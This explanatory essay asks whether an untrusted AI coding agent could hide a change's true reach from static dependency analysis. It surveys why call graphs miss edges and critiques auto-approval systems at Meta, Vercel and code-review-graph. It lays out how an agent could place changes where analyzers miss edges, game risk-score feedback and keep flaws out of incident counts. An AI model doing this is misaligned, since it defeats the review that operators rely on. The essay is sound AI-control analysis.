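# Can an untrusted coding agent hide a change's true reach from static dependency analysis?

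## What does an impact estimate say about a code change?

Static analysis works out what a program can do by reading its code, without running it. Compilers have relied on it since the early 1960s, according to the textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025). Bug finders now use it too, as do editor features that jump from a function to the places that call it. Another use is change impact analysis, which predicts what else in a program a proposed edit can affect. For instance, changing the function that reads files may break anything that reads files. The prediction is called an impact estimate, and it is either a set of program parts or a score derived from such a set, often under the name "blast radius". Nobody can directly observe the change's true reach, meaning everything whose behaviour the change can alter, so the estimate is used in its place.

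These estimates matter more now that AI systems write so much code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes human review as a growing bottleneck. A tool that can mark a change as minor saves reviewers time, and some teams use that mark to help decide whether a person looks at the change at all. But most impact analysis was developed for cooperative programmers. An untrusted coding agent is an AI system that writes code changes and whose operator doesn't assume it shares their aims. Whether an estimate is still informative when such an agent wrote the change depends first on how tools compute it.

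### Following the calls backward

Most impact estimates start from a graph. In a call graph, each node is a function, a named block of code that other code can run, and each edge points from a function to one it can call. Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, give the example of a function drawSquare that calls drawLine. Changing drawLine may change how squares are drawn, so the impact travels from the called function back to its caller, against the direction of the edge.

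A dependency graph includes more kinds of connection. *TDAD* (2026) builds one for Python projects, with nodes for files, functions, classes and tests. Its edges record calls, imports between files, inheritance between classes, and which test exercises which code. Other tools build coarser graphs. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) uses one node per directory and draws an edge wherever a file in one directory imports a file in another. Coarse graphs are smaller but leave out detail. The smallest Java project that Musco and colleagues studied has about 330 functions and 890 calls, but only 7 packages with 13 dependencies between them.

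Whatever the nodes are, the computation is much the same:

1. Find the functions that the change edits.
2. Find every function with an edge into one of them. These are the direct callers.
3. Find the callers of those callers, and keep going until a pass turns up nothing new.
4. Report the collected set, or a number computed from it.

Tiwari and colleagues write this as BR(Δ) = Δ ∪ {m : m →* d for some d in Δ}, where Δ is the set of changed modules and m →* d means that a chain of dependencies leads from m to d. Such estimates are appealing because they are fast. Once Musco and colleagues had built their graphs, one prediction took less than 45 milliseconds, while running a project's tests took from three seconds to six and a half minutes.

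Now suppose that a change edits a function f. Functions a and b call f directly in the source code, so the graph has an edge for each call. A third function, c, runs whichever function is named in a settings file, which currently names f. The source contains no call from c to f, so the graph has no edge between them. This is a missed edge, a dependency that exists when the program runs but is absent from the static graph. The tool reports only a and b, two of the three affected callers, and its output is the same as it would be if c did not exist.

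One missed edge can hide more than one function. If ten more functions reach f only through c, the backward walk misses them too, and the tool finds only 2 of the 13 callers.

Musco and colleagues give a nearly identical example with a multiplication function, mul. The power and factorial functions call mul directly, and the graph shows these calls. Another function, op, calls mul by reflection, which lets a program find and call code by a name computed while it runs. When someone introduces a fault into mul, the test for op fails, although the prediction had left that test out.

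### Two kinds of error

Recall is the share of the truly affected parts that the tool reports. Precision is the share of the reported parts that are truly affected. If R is the reported set and T the true one, then

recall = |R ∩ T| / |T| and precision = |R ∩ T| / |R|.

In the example of f, the estimate has perfect precision (2/2) but a recall of only 2/3, because it left out one of the three callers. The same two measures apply to the edges of a call graph. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) warns that a smaller graph is not necessarily more precise, because it may just have lower recall. This also applies to impact estimates. A short list of affected functions can mean that the change affects little or that the call graph is missing edges, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone.

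Soundness is a stricter standard than high recall. In *A Study of Call Graph Construction for JVM-Hosted Languages*, Ali, Lai and colleagues define a sound call graph as one that contains every function and every call that can arise in any execution. An analyzer that finds every call made in a set of test runs has 100% recall on those runs but may still be unsound. The meaning of "sound" also depends on the tool's purpose. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call a verification tool sound when it misses no errors, but an automated testing tool sound when every error it reports is genuine. For an impact estimate, soundness matters in the first sense, that nothing is missing.

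No tool can have perfect recall and perfect precision on every program. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953. Informally, for any interesting question about what programs do, no procedure answers it correctly for all programs. For example, if a function g calls f only after a long calculation finishes, a change to f reaches g only if that calculation finishes. A tool that always determined reach exactly could therefore tell, for any calculation, whether it ends, which Turing's work on the halting problem had already ruled out. Møller and Schwartzbach make the same argument with a variable whose value changes only if a calculation stops.

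Rice's theorem allows for tools that err in one direction only. An analyzer can add the edge from g to f whenever the call appears in the text, so that it sometimes overstates the reach but never understates it. At the extreme, a tool could mark the whole program as affected by every change, which would be sound but useless. So the theorem does not explain why the tool missed c, since the tool could have assumed that c may call anything. People who build analyzers mostly avoid such assumptions because they would produce more results than a user could handle. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that every realistic whole-program analysis tool known to its writers makes unsound choices on purpose.

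Musco and colleagues measured the tradeoff between precision and recall. They seeded about 17,000 small faults into ten Java projects, ran the tests, and compared the failing tests with those predicted by each of four call graphs. For faults in Gson, a Google library, that altered a comparison such as "less than", a basic call graph predicted every failing test in 36% of cases. Adding edges for class inheritance raised that to 93%, but average precision dropped from 0.43 to 0.17. Across the whole study, they judged the basic graph the best compromise because they scored each graph by its F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives the two equal weight.

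That weighting is reasonable for a developer deciding which tests to run first, but it is hard to defend for a security check. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a steady stream of them leads people to stop reading warnings. But a reviewer can at least see a false alarm, investigate it and dismiss it, whereas a missed edge gives nobody a reason to look. *In Defense of Soundiness* lists security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This seems right for a bug finder, since every hole it finds is a gain and a hole it misses leaves the user no worse off than before. The case is different when a low impact estimate exempts a change from scrutiny, because people then act on what the tool did not find.

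### An author who may want a small estimate

A claim that a safeguard works needs a threat model, which states the conditions under which the safeguard is supposed to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning systems, divides a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It warns that without these assumptions, a claim of security is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. All three are fairly easy to specify for a coding agent.

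An untrusted coding agent may aim for an impact estimate below its change's true reach. Even without a larger plan, an agent would have the same incentive as a saboteur if it had learned in training that small-looking changes get accepted more often.

The agent may also be able to read the tool's code or run it. Tiwari and colleagues have published the code of Assay, and they let coding agents call its blast-radius query while they work. *TDAD* likewise gives the agent a file listing the tests that its change affects. Agents break less when they have information about what depends on their edits, but this access means that the agent writing a change may get the estimate before any reviewer does.

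The agent writes the change, including source code and any settings, tests and build files the project lets it edit. The natural limit on its capabilities is the analyzer itself, because an agent that can rewrite the tool or forge its output can bypass the check entirely, a problem that access control should address.

If an analyzer finds 90% of the dependency edges in a sample of projects by honest programmers, it will probably do about as well on the next such project, because the edges it misses depend on programmers' ordinary habits. That measured recall is a poor guide to a change by an author who wants a low impact estimate, since the author can choose code whose edges the analyzer misses. A single missed edge in the right place is enough to hide the change's true reach.

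Tiwari and colleagues tested Assay's merge gate, the check that decides whether a change may join the main code, against nine scripted misbehaviours, including forged records and the deletion of a failing test. The gate blocked all nine, but none of them tried to keep a dependency out of the graph. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the same people wrote the attacks and the checks. They also acknowledge that Assay's import graph misses some dependencies even when nobody is hiding them, so they want every index to report its edge recall.

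A low estimate would not stand out either. In FastAPI, a Python web framework, an edit to the central package reaches 177 of 195 modules, but an edit to the median module reaches only that module. Many of the 195 modules are documentation examples. In Axum, a Rust framework, the median module also reaches only itself.

### Where a change reaches and what it does there

An impact estimate based on backward reachability depends only on which functions a change edits, not on what the edit does to them. Correcting a typo in an error message and disabling a password check get the same estimate if both edits are in the same function. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (2016) describes one analysis that disregards the meaning of the change and returns an upper bound on what the change can affect, and a second that takes the meaning into account. Even a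 correct estimate of where a change reaches may not show what the change does there. A function with a single caller has a tiny reach, but if that caller decides who may log in, editing the function could still let an attacker in.

Measurements can also confuse a change's reach with its effect. Musco and colleagues score impact predictions against the tests that fail. In their example, the power function calls mul, but its test passes, so they count the predicted impact as a false alarm. The prediction may still be right about reach, since the change may have reached power without causing a failure that the test could detect. Precision scores of this sort therefore mix reach with effect. Recall scores are a cleaner measure of reach, at least when the tests run reliably, because a change must reach a test to make it fail.

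*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second question by training a language model to predict which services and libraries a change will break, and comparing it with plain reachability. Reachability flags components that depend on the changed part but tolerate the change, and it misses any component connected only by a link that the graph lacks. On the paper's synthetic test systems, reachability had an F-score of 0.431, compared with 0.571 for the trained model. Links missing from the graph accounted for 34.8% of the broken components, but this is not a rate for real software, because the researchers built hidden links into the test systems.

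Su and colleagues also prove a more general result, a lower bound on the error of any predictor that uses only the extracted graph and the change. Two systems can have identical extracted graphs but differ in their hidden links, or in how well their components tolerate a change. The predictor must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one whenever the outcomes differ. Its expected squared error cannot fall below the average variance of the true outcome given the graph and the change. This bound applies to a learned model as much as to a simple backward walk. To get below it, a predictor needs information from outside the graph, such as the results of running the components that might break.

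## Which decisions now depend on such estimates?

Most teams propose code changes as pull requests, which someone approves before the changes join the main code. Teams have often kept pull requests small so that people could read them, but AI agents tend to produce a whole feature at once. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026) reports that Rootly, an incident-management company, dropped its limit of a few hundred lines per pull request and now judges a change by its blast radius, meaning how much of the system it could affect.

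Some products use such a judgement to approve changes. Unblocked, a code-review tool, can approve a pull request on its own if the risk score is low and its review finds no issues. GraphScope's *You and Your LLM Can't Review Thousands of PRs at Once* (2026) describes a tool that computes each pull request's blast radius from a graph of the code and labels some pull requests "auto-merge-candidate". GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* is a more cautious plan that introduces a risk level, but no decision depends on it yet.

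These tools vary in what they compute. Rootly's AI reviewer, for example, considers which user-facing behaviour would break if the change had a bug, which it can do without a dependency graph. Missed edges directly affect only estimates that come from a graph. Three systems have public descriptions detailed enough to tell what they use: RADAR at Meta, an auto-merge agent at Vercel, and an open-source tool called code-review-graph.

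### Meta's learned risk score

Engineers at Meta call a proposed change a "diff" and say that it "lands" when it joins the main code. In a single year the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some diffs land before anyone has read them. Most diffs go through these stages:

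1. RADAR checks who or what wrote the diff, and whether that source is eligible.
2. Fixed rules, which the paper calls static heuristics, exclude sensitive material such as open-source code and code that needs extra reviews. They look at metadata and file paths and do not trace calls.
3. A model gives the diff a Diff Risk Score, which must fall below a threshold.
4. A large language model (LLM) reads the code. It must put every change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a way around a login check, sends the diff to a person.
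5. Deterministic validation checks run before the diff lands.

The thresholds are percentiles of the risk score. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify, and at P50, the lower half qualify. The threshold depends on the author and is strictest for humans.

| Who or what wrote the diff | Default threshold | What happens if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A human engineer | P5 | It can land at once. A person reviews it afterwards, unless it also meets stricter criteria |
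| An AI agent using an allowlisted prompt | P50 | It lands without human review, after a delay in which a person can still reject it |
| Other AI sources | P20 | The same |
| A fixed rewriting script | None | It lands without any review of the individual diff, because Meta vetted the script |

Each prompt, called a runbook, covers one type of task, such as fixing broken tests. To qualify, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts (landed changes that were later undone) and few rejections by human reviewers. Some runbooks with good records may land up to 2,000 diffs a day. Organizations at Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has loosened its threshold so far that the score no longer filters diffs from bots, leaving the decision to the LLM reviewer.

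The Diff Risk Score is older than RADAR. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, developed it for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when Meta used to stop most changes from landing. They trained models on past diffs, some of which had caused severe incidents. The version then in production was a logistic regression with about a dozen predictors, including the number of files changed, the author's experience with the code, and whether an earlier diff that caused an incident had touched the same file. None of the predictors they describe comes from a call graph. The score isn't strictly an impact estimate, because it estimates how likely a change is to cause trouble rather than how much of the program it can affect, but it is also used to decide whether a person looks at the change.

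The risk score predicts incidents well enough to be useful. Holding back the 10% of diffs that the regression rated riskiest caught 27.9% of the incidents, and an LLM trained on past diffs caught about one and a half times as many. Meta (2025) says that using the score allowed it to land more than 10,000 changes during one code freeze in 2024 with minimal effect on its services, and by 2025 it was using the score in 19 ways. The company describes the score as an imperfect, statistical understanding of risk.

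RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720. The diffs it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This comparison is observational. RADAR selects diffs that already look safe, and those would probably cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

The 2024 figures, which predate RADAR, give a rough idea of how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. When the regression held back the riskier half of diffs, it caught 84.6% of incidents. The safer half caused the other 15.4%, so its incident rate was less than a fifth of the riskier half's. The rest of the gap may come from the simple tasks that runbooks cover or from mistakes that the LLM reviewer catches, and the published figures can't separate the two. Both RADAR rates also use all the diffs that RADAR reviewed as the denominator, including about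 204,000 that it did not land itself.

Adams and colleagues also report that the approval rate reached 60.31% when Meta relaxed a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. They conclude that safety outcomes remained stable. However, they pool the revert and incident rates across all the diffs instead of reporting them separately for before and after the threshold changed, so readers can't check whether either rate moved.

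Abreu and colleagues do not discuss a diff author who wants a low score, though their discussion of threats to validity is otherwise fairly thorough. They mention that Meta did not assign diffs at random, that engineers may fix a problem without declaring an incident, and that blame can be hard to assign when several changes land close together. The omission matters because the interface they describe shows developers why a diff got its score and what they could do to lower it. That advice can help an honest engineer make a change safer, but an agent with the same feedback could learn to lower the score without making its changes any safer. The agent would still have to get past the LLM that reads the code.

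*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that Amazon's Prime Video could use to decide which changes to deploy during live events, when it otherwise blocks all of them. An LLM extracts the model's inputs from the text of each change. The paper describes this as a practical benefit because nobody has to maintain static analysis tools for each programming language. On data from 2024, the model had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, so it missed about a fifth of the risky changes even though nobody was trying to fool it.

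### Vercel's language-model classifier

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (2026) describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses an LLM to sort pull requests by risk in the repository that holds its marketing site, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. Google's Gemini model reads the edited lines, title and description of each pull request and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. An agent then approves the LOW ones. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

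Vercel introduces the classifier by saying that a documentation fix and an authentication change have different blast radiuses, but the classifier doesn't compute what depends on the change. It must quote lines from the edit before choosing a label, which ties its answer to the code rather than to a title that makes the change sound safe. If it finds no evidence of risk, it chooses LOW. But a harmful effect that depends on code outside the edit may leave no evidence in the edited lines, and the LOW label would then mislead the reviewer much as a missed dependency edge would.

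The company says it tuned the classifier to err towards HIGH. The classifier marked 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as HIGH, so 7% and 8%, respectively, got the LOW label during ordinary work. Some of those may have been harmless, and a rule that sends certain protected files to their designated reviewers could still have caught others.

During the trial, Vercel merged 671 LOW-risk pull requests without review and reverted none of them. It puts the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the revert rate at 0.6%. Among LOW-risk pull requests that people did review, it reverted 2 of 513. Vercel calls these the control group, but review was optional for LOW-risk changes, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Two reverts are also too few to show that either group was safer. If skipping review made no difference, both would still have fallen in the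 reviewed group about 19% of the time.

There is still a good case for the policy. Before the trial, people had approved more than half of the pull requests without comment. The one rollback that caused an incident during the trial came from a change the classifier had marked HIGH and a person had approved. Reviewers now handle about 5 pull requests a week instead of 13, and 27.2% of reviews of HIGH-risk changes raised a security concern, up from 6.3%. If authors are honest, moving attention from trivial changes to risky ones may well make the code safer overall.

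Vercel also tries to protect the classifier from attack. The model has no tools and can return only the two labels, so text hidden in a pull request can't make it run commands. The system strips some invisible characters from the input, which can carry instructions that a person would not see. Each new version must resist three scripted attempts to manipulate the model. First-time contributors and placeholder accounts never get automatic approval, whatever the label. Vercel admits that none of this is certain to work, and cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences 71% to 100% of the time.

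It then concludes that the worst outcome of a successful attack is "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". This is right about what the classifier itself can do, but it understates the possible harm, because a successful attack makes the classifier label a change "low-risk" when it isn't. The worst outcome is whatever harm the mislabelled change can do once it runs in production.

Two of Vercel's rules limit that harm without relying on the model. Pull requests that touch 100 or more files are always rated HIGH, and protected files always need a human reviewer. But the second rule depends only on where an edit is, so an edit to an unprotected helper function can change how protected code behaves without triggering the rule. Vercel also gives no reason why an attack should succeed only once. It watches revert and rollback rates for signs of trouble, so an attack that worked could keep working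 until someone noticed its effects.

The restriction on authors does little to stop an untrusted coding agent. It keeps out strangers, but a company's own agent may submit its work under an established engineer's account. The three scripted attacks do not cover this case either, because they test whether text can manipulate the model, not whether the model recognizes harmful code that takes effect elsewhere in the program.

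### A static graph and a circular test

The third system, *code-review-graph*, does use static dependency analysis. According to the project's own PyPI page, it parses a repository into a graph whose nodes are functions, classes and imports, and whose edges record calls, inheritance and test coverage. The tool follows these edges backward from a changed file.

The result is mainly meant to determine which files an AI assistant reads during a review. A missed edge could therefore do harm even if the tool approved nothing, because the assistant might never open the affected file. The tool can also block changes through an optional setting that turns its risk-scored review into a merge gate, according to the README for version 2.3.8, reproduced on Socket's *code-review-graph* page.

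By default the search goes only two steps from the change, which keeps the result short enough to be useful. Affected functions further away are left out, even if the graph contains every edge. For example, if function A calls B, B calls C, and C calls the edited function, the search finds B and C but not A.

According to the PyPI page for the version released in May 2026, the analysis "never misses an actually impacted file" and has a recall of 1.0 on 13 past changes from six open-source projects. Measuring recall requires a list of the files that each change really affected, and the benchmark took that list from the tool's own graph. A file counted as affected if the change had edited it, or if the graph had a call or import edge from it to an edited file.

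In the earlier example, function f has direct callers a and b, and a caller c that the graph misses. If each function has its own file, the benchmark's list of affected files contains the files of f, a and b. The tool follows the same edges and reports all three, so its recall is 3/3 even though it missed c. More generally, if G is the list taken from the graph and R is the set that the tool reports, R contains everything in G by design, so |R ∩ G| / |G| equals 1 however many edges the graph lacks.

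pantheon-org's *tirth8205-code-review-graph*, an outside guide to the benchmark, makes this criticism, and the maintainers have since accepted it. Their newer README calls the measurement "circular by construction" and presents the recall of 1.0 as an upper bound. The average precision of 0.546 in the same table is hard to interpret too. The ground truth covers files one step from the edit, while the tool by default searches two. Some of the files that the benchmark counts as false alarms may therefore be ones that the change really does reach.

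The maintainers added a second test, based on each project's history, as an independent check. It gives the tool one file from a past change and compares the tool's prediction with the other files the author edited in that change. As of August 2, 2026, the tool predicted no files for any change the test graded. The maintainers attribute this to a fault in the test, not to a true recall of zero, so they quote no accuracy figure from it. They expect the numbers to be substantially lower than 1.0 once the test works.

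Even a working version would measure something slightly different from reach, because authors often edit files together that don't depend on each other and leave many affected files unchanged. The failing tests that Musco and colleagues used were a better ground truth in this respect. To their credit, the code-review-graph maintainers published the problem, but the tool has no independent measurement of how much it misses, even on code by honest authors.

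### What reverts and incidents can measure

Meta and Vercel count what went wrong after changes landed instead of relying on a circular benchmark. This is much better evidence because it comes from software in use. But a harmful change is counted only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from an unnamed large technology company, explicitly limits itself to outages that engineers could attribute to a particular change.

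Suppose a fraction h of landed changes is harmful, and people notice and trace a fraction d of those. The rate they observe is then h × d. For honest mistakes, d is probably fairly high, because the programmer has done nothing to hide them. If a programmer accidentally breaks the checkout page, for example, customers soon complain. A low observed rate over hundreds of thousands of changes is therefore good evidence that serious accidents are rare, though some mistakes take a long time to surface.

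Concealment lowers d, because an author who wants a flaw to stay unnoticed will avoid anything that causes an outage or a complaint. A low observed rate is therefore compatible with almost any value of h. To take an invented example, if one in every 1,000 of the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed had a concealed flaw, there would be about 330 flawed diffs. If people noticed 1% of them, Meta would see about three incidents, too few to stand out.

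Vercel's bound of 0.6% has the same limitation, since it applies to reverts and not to harmful changes. It isn't very tight even for honest mistakes. The repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, and 58% of them now merge without human review, so a revert rate of 0.6% would mean more than one bad merge a week. That may be acceptable when the usual result is a broken page that someone can quickly restore, but less so if even one of those merges could be deliberate sabotage.

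At Meta, incident counts also shape later decisions. The Diff Risk Score is trained on past diffs that did or did not cause incidents, so if nobody traced a concealed flaw to its diff, that diff would count as safe in the training data. Runbooks get looser thresholds and higher daily limits based on their records of incidents, reverts and rejections. A runbook that introduced flaws unnoticed for 60 days could therefore have a clean record and qualify for the P50 threshold.

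## Why can't an analyzer see every call?

Most calls are easy to find because the source code names the function. Some names could refer to several functions, but an analyzer can usually list the candidates and draw an edge to each. For example, a Java program might add an item to a variable that holds one of two kinds of list, each with its own function for adding items. Reif (2021) reports in *Novel Approaches to Systematically Evaluating and Constructing Call Graphs for Java Software* that one analyzer would draw edges to those two functions, a second to three and a third to four. The extra edges make the graphs less precise, but none of these tools misses the real call.

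Sometimes an analyzer can't narrow down the possible targets of a call, usually because the choice depends on something outside the code it reads, such as a settings file. It can then guess the target from clues elsewhere in the program, draw edges to every possible target, or skip the call. Honest programmers routinely use features that cause this problem.

### Reflection and the OPAL example

Reflection lets a program work with code its developers have never seen. A testing framework, for instance, can use it to find and run the test functions in any project. An analyzer can detect a reflective call but may not have the name of its target. Sometimes the name is in the call itself. If the program computes the name earlier, the analyzer has to trace it through the code. The program may also read the name from a file that the analyzer never opens.

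Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, give a short example that involves OPAL, an analysis framework for Java. Java code consists of classes, each of which defines a kind of object and the functions that go with it. The example has a class called Target, whose function hello prints a greeting, and a main function that does the following:

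1. It stores the text "Target" in a variable.
2. It passes the variable to Class.forName, Java's built-in function for finding a class by name.
3. It creates an object of the class it found.
4. It treats the object as a Target and calls hello.

Anyone who reads the program can see that main calls hello, but OPAL's graph has no edge between them, even with all its reflection support switched on. When OPAL reaches the call to Class.forName, it checks whether the class name is a string constant (text written out in the code) and, if so, looks up the class. The example supplies a variable instead, so the check returns nothing. OPAL then has no record of what kind of object the program creates and can't determine which function the last step calls. An impact estimate based on this graph would omit main from the reach of any change to hello.

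Rafieian and colleagues conclude that the cause is reflection with a class name that isn't constant, rather than reflection in general. A user therefore learns very little from a statement that a tool "supports reflection". They imagine a security analyst who relies on OPAL's graph and believes `hello` is unreachable, because OPAL doesn't warn that it dropped anything. OPAL could give a warning, since its code has a separate branch for class names it can't resolve, and the researchers added a warning message there.

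Other analyzers try to guess the class from how the program later uses the object. In the example, main treats the object as a Target, which reveals the class. According to Reif, the first static analysis of reflection in Java, by Livshits and colleagues in 2005, used this clue. It also traced text through the program to reflective calls, and let users supply any names that came from outside the program. In lecture slides on the method, Smaragdakis argues that guessing more widely is "more sound", but notes that earlier analyses mostly looked for clues within a single function, to limit false edges and computing time.

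Soot, another Java analyzer, has an option to treat a reflective call as if it could create an object of any class in the program. Reif points out that this can turn one of Soot's more selective algorithms into a much cruder one that ignores which classes the program actually uses.

### Code and settings from elsewhere

Dynamic imports let a program load optional parts only when needed, and let users add plugins that the original developers never saw. The analyzer may not know the module's name, as with reflection, and may not have its code if that is outside the project. Even a known name may not identify the code, since a Java program can load several incompatible versions of the same class. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, analyses for Java usually rely on an unstated assumption that no dynamic loading happens. They then miss both the calls into a loaded module and any calls it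 makes back into the program.

Configuration-driven dispatch lets the people who run a program change its behaviour without editing its code. For example, a company might use a small database on developers' laptops and a large one in production. The source code contains a call to a database, but a settings file determines which one.

Many Java programs use dependency injection, in which a class declares what kind of object it needs and a framework creates and supplies it. This lets developers replace one part of a program without rewriting the parts that use it. *DIRTS* (Hundsdorfer, Elsner and Pretschner, 2023) describes an application whose classes ask for a DataSource, meaning any object that can provide a database connection. An XML settings file tells the framework to supply a temporary database held in memory. A developer then adds a class for the PostgreSQL database system and changes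 the settings file to name the new class. Every class that asks for a DataSource now gets a different one, although nobody edited those classes.

This matters for tools that predict which tests a change affects, a form of impact analysis. The researchers discuss three of them, STARTS, Ekstazi and HyRTS, which read only Java files and so can overlook the edit to the settings. They examined 228 past changes that edited lines related to dependency injection, across nine projects. In seven of these changes, STARTS missed tests that the change clearly affected. Five of the seven came from one project, so the rate probably varies a lot between projects.

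Their tool, DIRTS, also reads the settings files. It draws an edge from each place that requests an object to every class that might supply it. This works because the researchers built in the rules of three popular frameworks. Another framework would need its own rules.

### Objects rebuilt from stored data

Programs often save objects to a file or send them to another machine, and rebuild them later. *Seneca* (Santos, Mirakhorli and Shokri, 2024) gives the example of trained machine-learning models, which are saved to avoid training them again. When Java rebuilds an object, it may automatically run functions that the object's class defines for this purpose, such as one that checks the restored data. The program's source doesn't call these functions directly, and the stored data determines which of them run.

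Santos and colleagues illustrate this with a program that loads an animal shelter from a file. If the shelter holds a cat and a dog, Java runs the restoring functions of both classes. If it holds only a cat, the dog's function doesn't run. An analyzer can't tell whether the dog's function will run, because it reads the program and not the file.

Analyzers normally work out what kinds of objects a program can contain by finding where the code creates them. If a program only gets objects of a class by rebuilding them from stored data, a typical analyzer treats that class as unused. Most call-graph algorithms skip the automatic calls, while two simple ones include some of them along with many calls that can't happen. Seneca tracks which variables hold rebuilt data to work out which functions might run. In its evaluation, it handled all six kinds of automatic call without adding much to the running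 time.

### Generated code and native code

Some programs produce part of their own code while they run. A Java framework can generate a proxy, an object that stands in for another and passes each call to a handler. This makes it possible to log every call to an object, say, without writing a wrapper for each class by hand. JavaScript has a function called eval that runs any text as code. In both cases the analyzer lacks the code itself, which doesn't exist until the program runs. (Build scripts can also generate code, but they do so before the program starts.)

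*In Defense of Soundiness* explains that a practical analysis may treat eval as doing nothing unless it can work out in advance what text eval will run. Proxies are somewhat more predictable, and researchers have built a model of them for Doop, another Java analyzer. The model was off by default when Reif compared the tools.

Native code is machine code, often compiled from a language such as C, that programs in other languages can call. Programmers use it for speed or access to the operating system. A Java analyzer sees the call into native code but not what that code does, which may include calling back into Java or changing Java objects. Analyzers often come with handwritten descriptions of common native functions in Java's standard library. Rafieian and colleagues traced four missing edges in one program to a native function for which an analyzer called WALA had no description. Native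 code written by a project's own developers usually has no description. Reif wrote no tests for such code because none of the four frameworks he studied, Soot, WALA, Doop and OPAL, could follow calls from one language into another.

### Missed edges in plain-looking code

A programmer can cause a missed edge without directly using any of these features. Rafieian and colleagues found a program that uses a standard Java function to open a web connection. Inside the library, that function relies on a class name that isn't constant, so Soot couldn't determine what kind of connection the program received and missed 31 edges in the application's part of the graph.

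In another program, WALA missed a call because the object had passed through a map, a container that stores each value under a key. The algorithm had no model of maps, so it could not track objects from when they were stored to when they were retrieved. The researchers' AI agent for diagnosing missed edges first attributed the miss to reflection. It found the real cause only after an automatic check failed to confirm that explanation.

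Such cases may be the norm. The researchers identified causes of missed edges in a suite of small test programs, each written around one difficult feature, then looked for the same causes in real programs. Those causes explained only 2.9% of the missed edges in the real programs. Most of the others came from interactions among application code, libraries and frameworks. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the code that detected each cause was sometimes too specific to the program it came from. Still, a list of difficult language features seems to be a poor guide to where a particular graph is missing edges.

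### Why designers leave calls out on purpose

*In Defense of Soundiness* calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers every possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately leaves out some behaviour of a few that experts know are hard to analyse, such as reflection and eval. Designers could cover reflection, for example, by assuming that a reflective call may run any function. But then a change to almost any function would appear to affect every function that contains a reflective call, and everything that depends on those functions. These results would overwhelm the user and often take too long to compute, because each falsely assumed call adds work for the analysis.

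Even an analyzer with a soundness proof can miss calls, because the proof often covers only a simplified version of the language. Smaragdakis (2016), who co-wrote the manifesto, points out that an analysis that is sound for a restricted language is typically not sound for the full one.

Xalan, a Java program for transforming XML documents, has a helper function that receives the name of a class and loads the class by reflection. In Reif's tests, OPAL did not resolve this, and its call graph included only 49 of Xalan's 16,389 functions. An impact estimate based on that graph would show no callers for a change to any of the other 16,340 functions.

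Soot's settings made it treat every class as one that reflection might create. With one of its algorithms, it took almost 39 minutes and found 58,560 functions that could run, including those in Java's standard library. OPAL took 22 seconds and found 6,834. Reif inspected the results by hand and found that Soot's cautious approach had also introduced a great deal of imprecision. The tools differ in other ways, so their handling of reflection doesn't explain the whole gap.

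Within the same tool, a more precise algorithm can also miss more calls than a simpler one. Reif wrote 122 small tests, each checking whether a call graph includes the calls from a particular feature. Soot's two simplest algorithms passed 67 of them, and a more refined one passed 47. The simple algorithms add so many edges that they include some of the difficult calls by accident.

*Reflection-Aware Static Regression Test Selection* (Shi, Hadzi-Tanovic and colleagues, 2019) measured the tradeoff for test selection on 1,173 versions of 24 Java projects. When the test selection tool STARTS ignored reflection, selecting and running the tests took 69.1% of the time needed to run every test. The purely static methods that accounted for reflection missed no affected tests in the experiments, but they took at least 85.8% of the time, which lost more than half of the time saved. A method that also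 used information from running the program took 75.8%, but it could still miss tests if one test's outcome depended on which others had run before it.

Shi and colleagues call these results negative, which is accurate for a tool meant to save time. In a security check, the extra computing time could be acceptable as long as the list of affected parts stays short enough for a person to use.

Covering a difficult feature does not always add so much computation. The class-level version of DIRTS selected 19.6% of tests on average, fewer than STARTS, even though it also follows dependency injection. This is partly because it builds on a more precise method. Seneca also adds little overhead. However, researchers had to model one feature in detail to build each tool, and languages keep gaining features. In Reif's tests, Soot and Doop still lacked support for several features that Java had introduced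 in 2014.

An analyzer can usually leave out some calls sensibly when the programmer is honest. Someone who looks up a function's callers in an editor is helped more by getting most of them in a second than by getting a list of half the program. The missing calls also occur where the programmer needed a language feature that is hard to analyze, so they aren't placed to do the most damage.

The manifesto says that ignoring these features usually has significant consequences. In its example, an analysis that ignores reflection will probably omit most of the code in Eclipse, a large programming environment. The manifesto calls on researchers to state which features an analysis leaves out and to measure the effect, but it doesn't discuss someone who picks a feature because analyzers ignore it. Reif names vulnerability analysis as a use for which unsoundness is unacceptable, or at least should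 be minimized.

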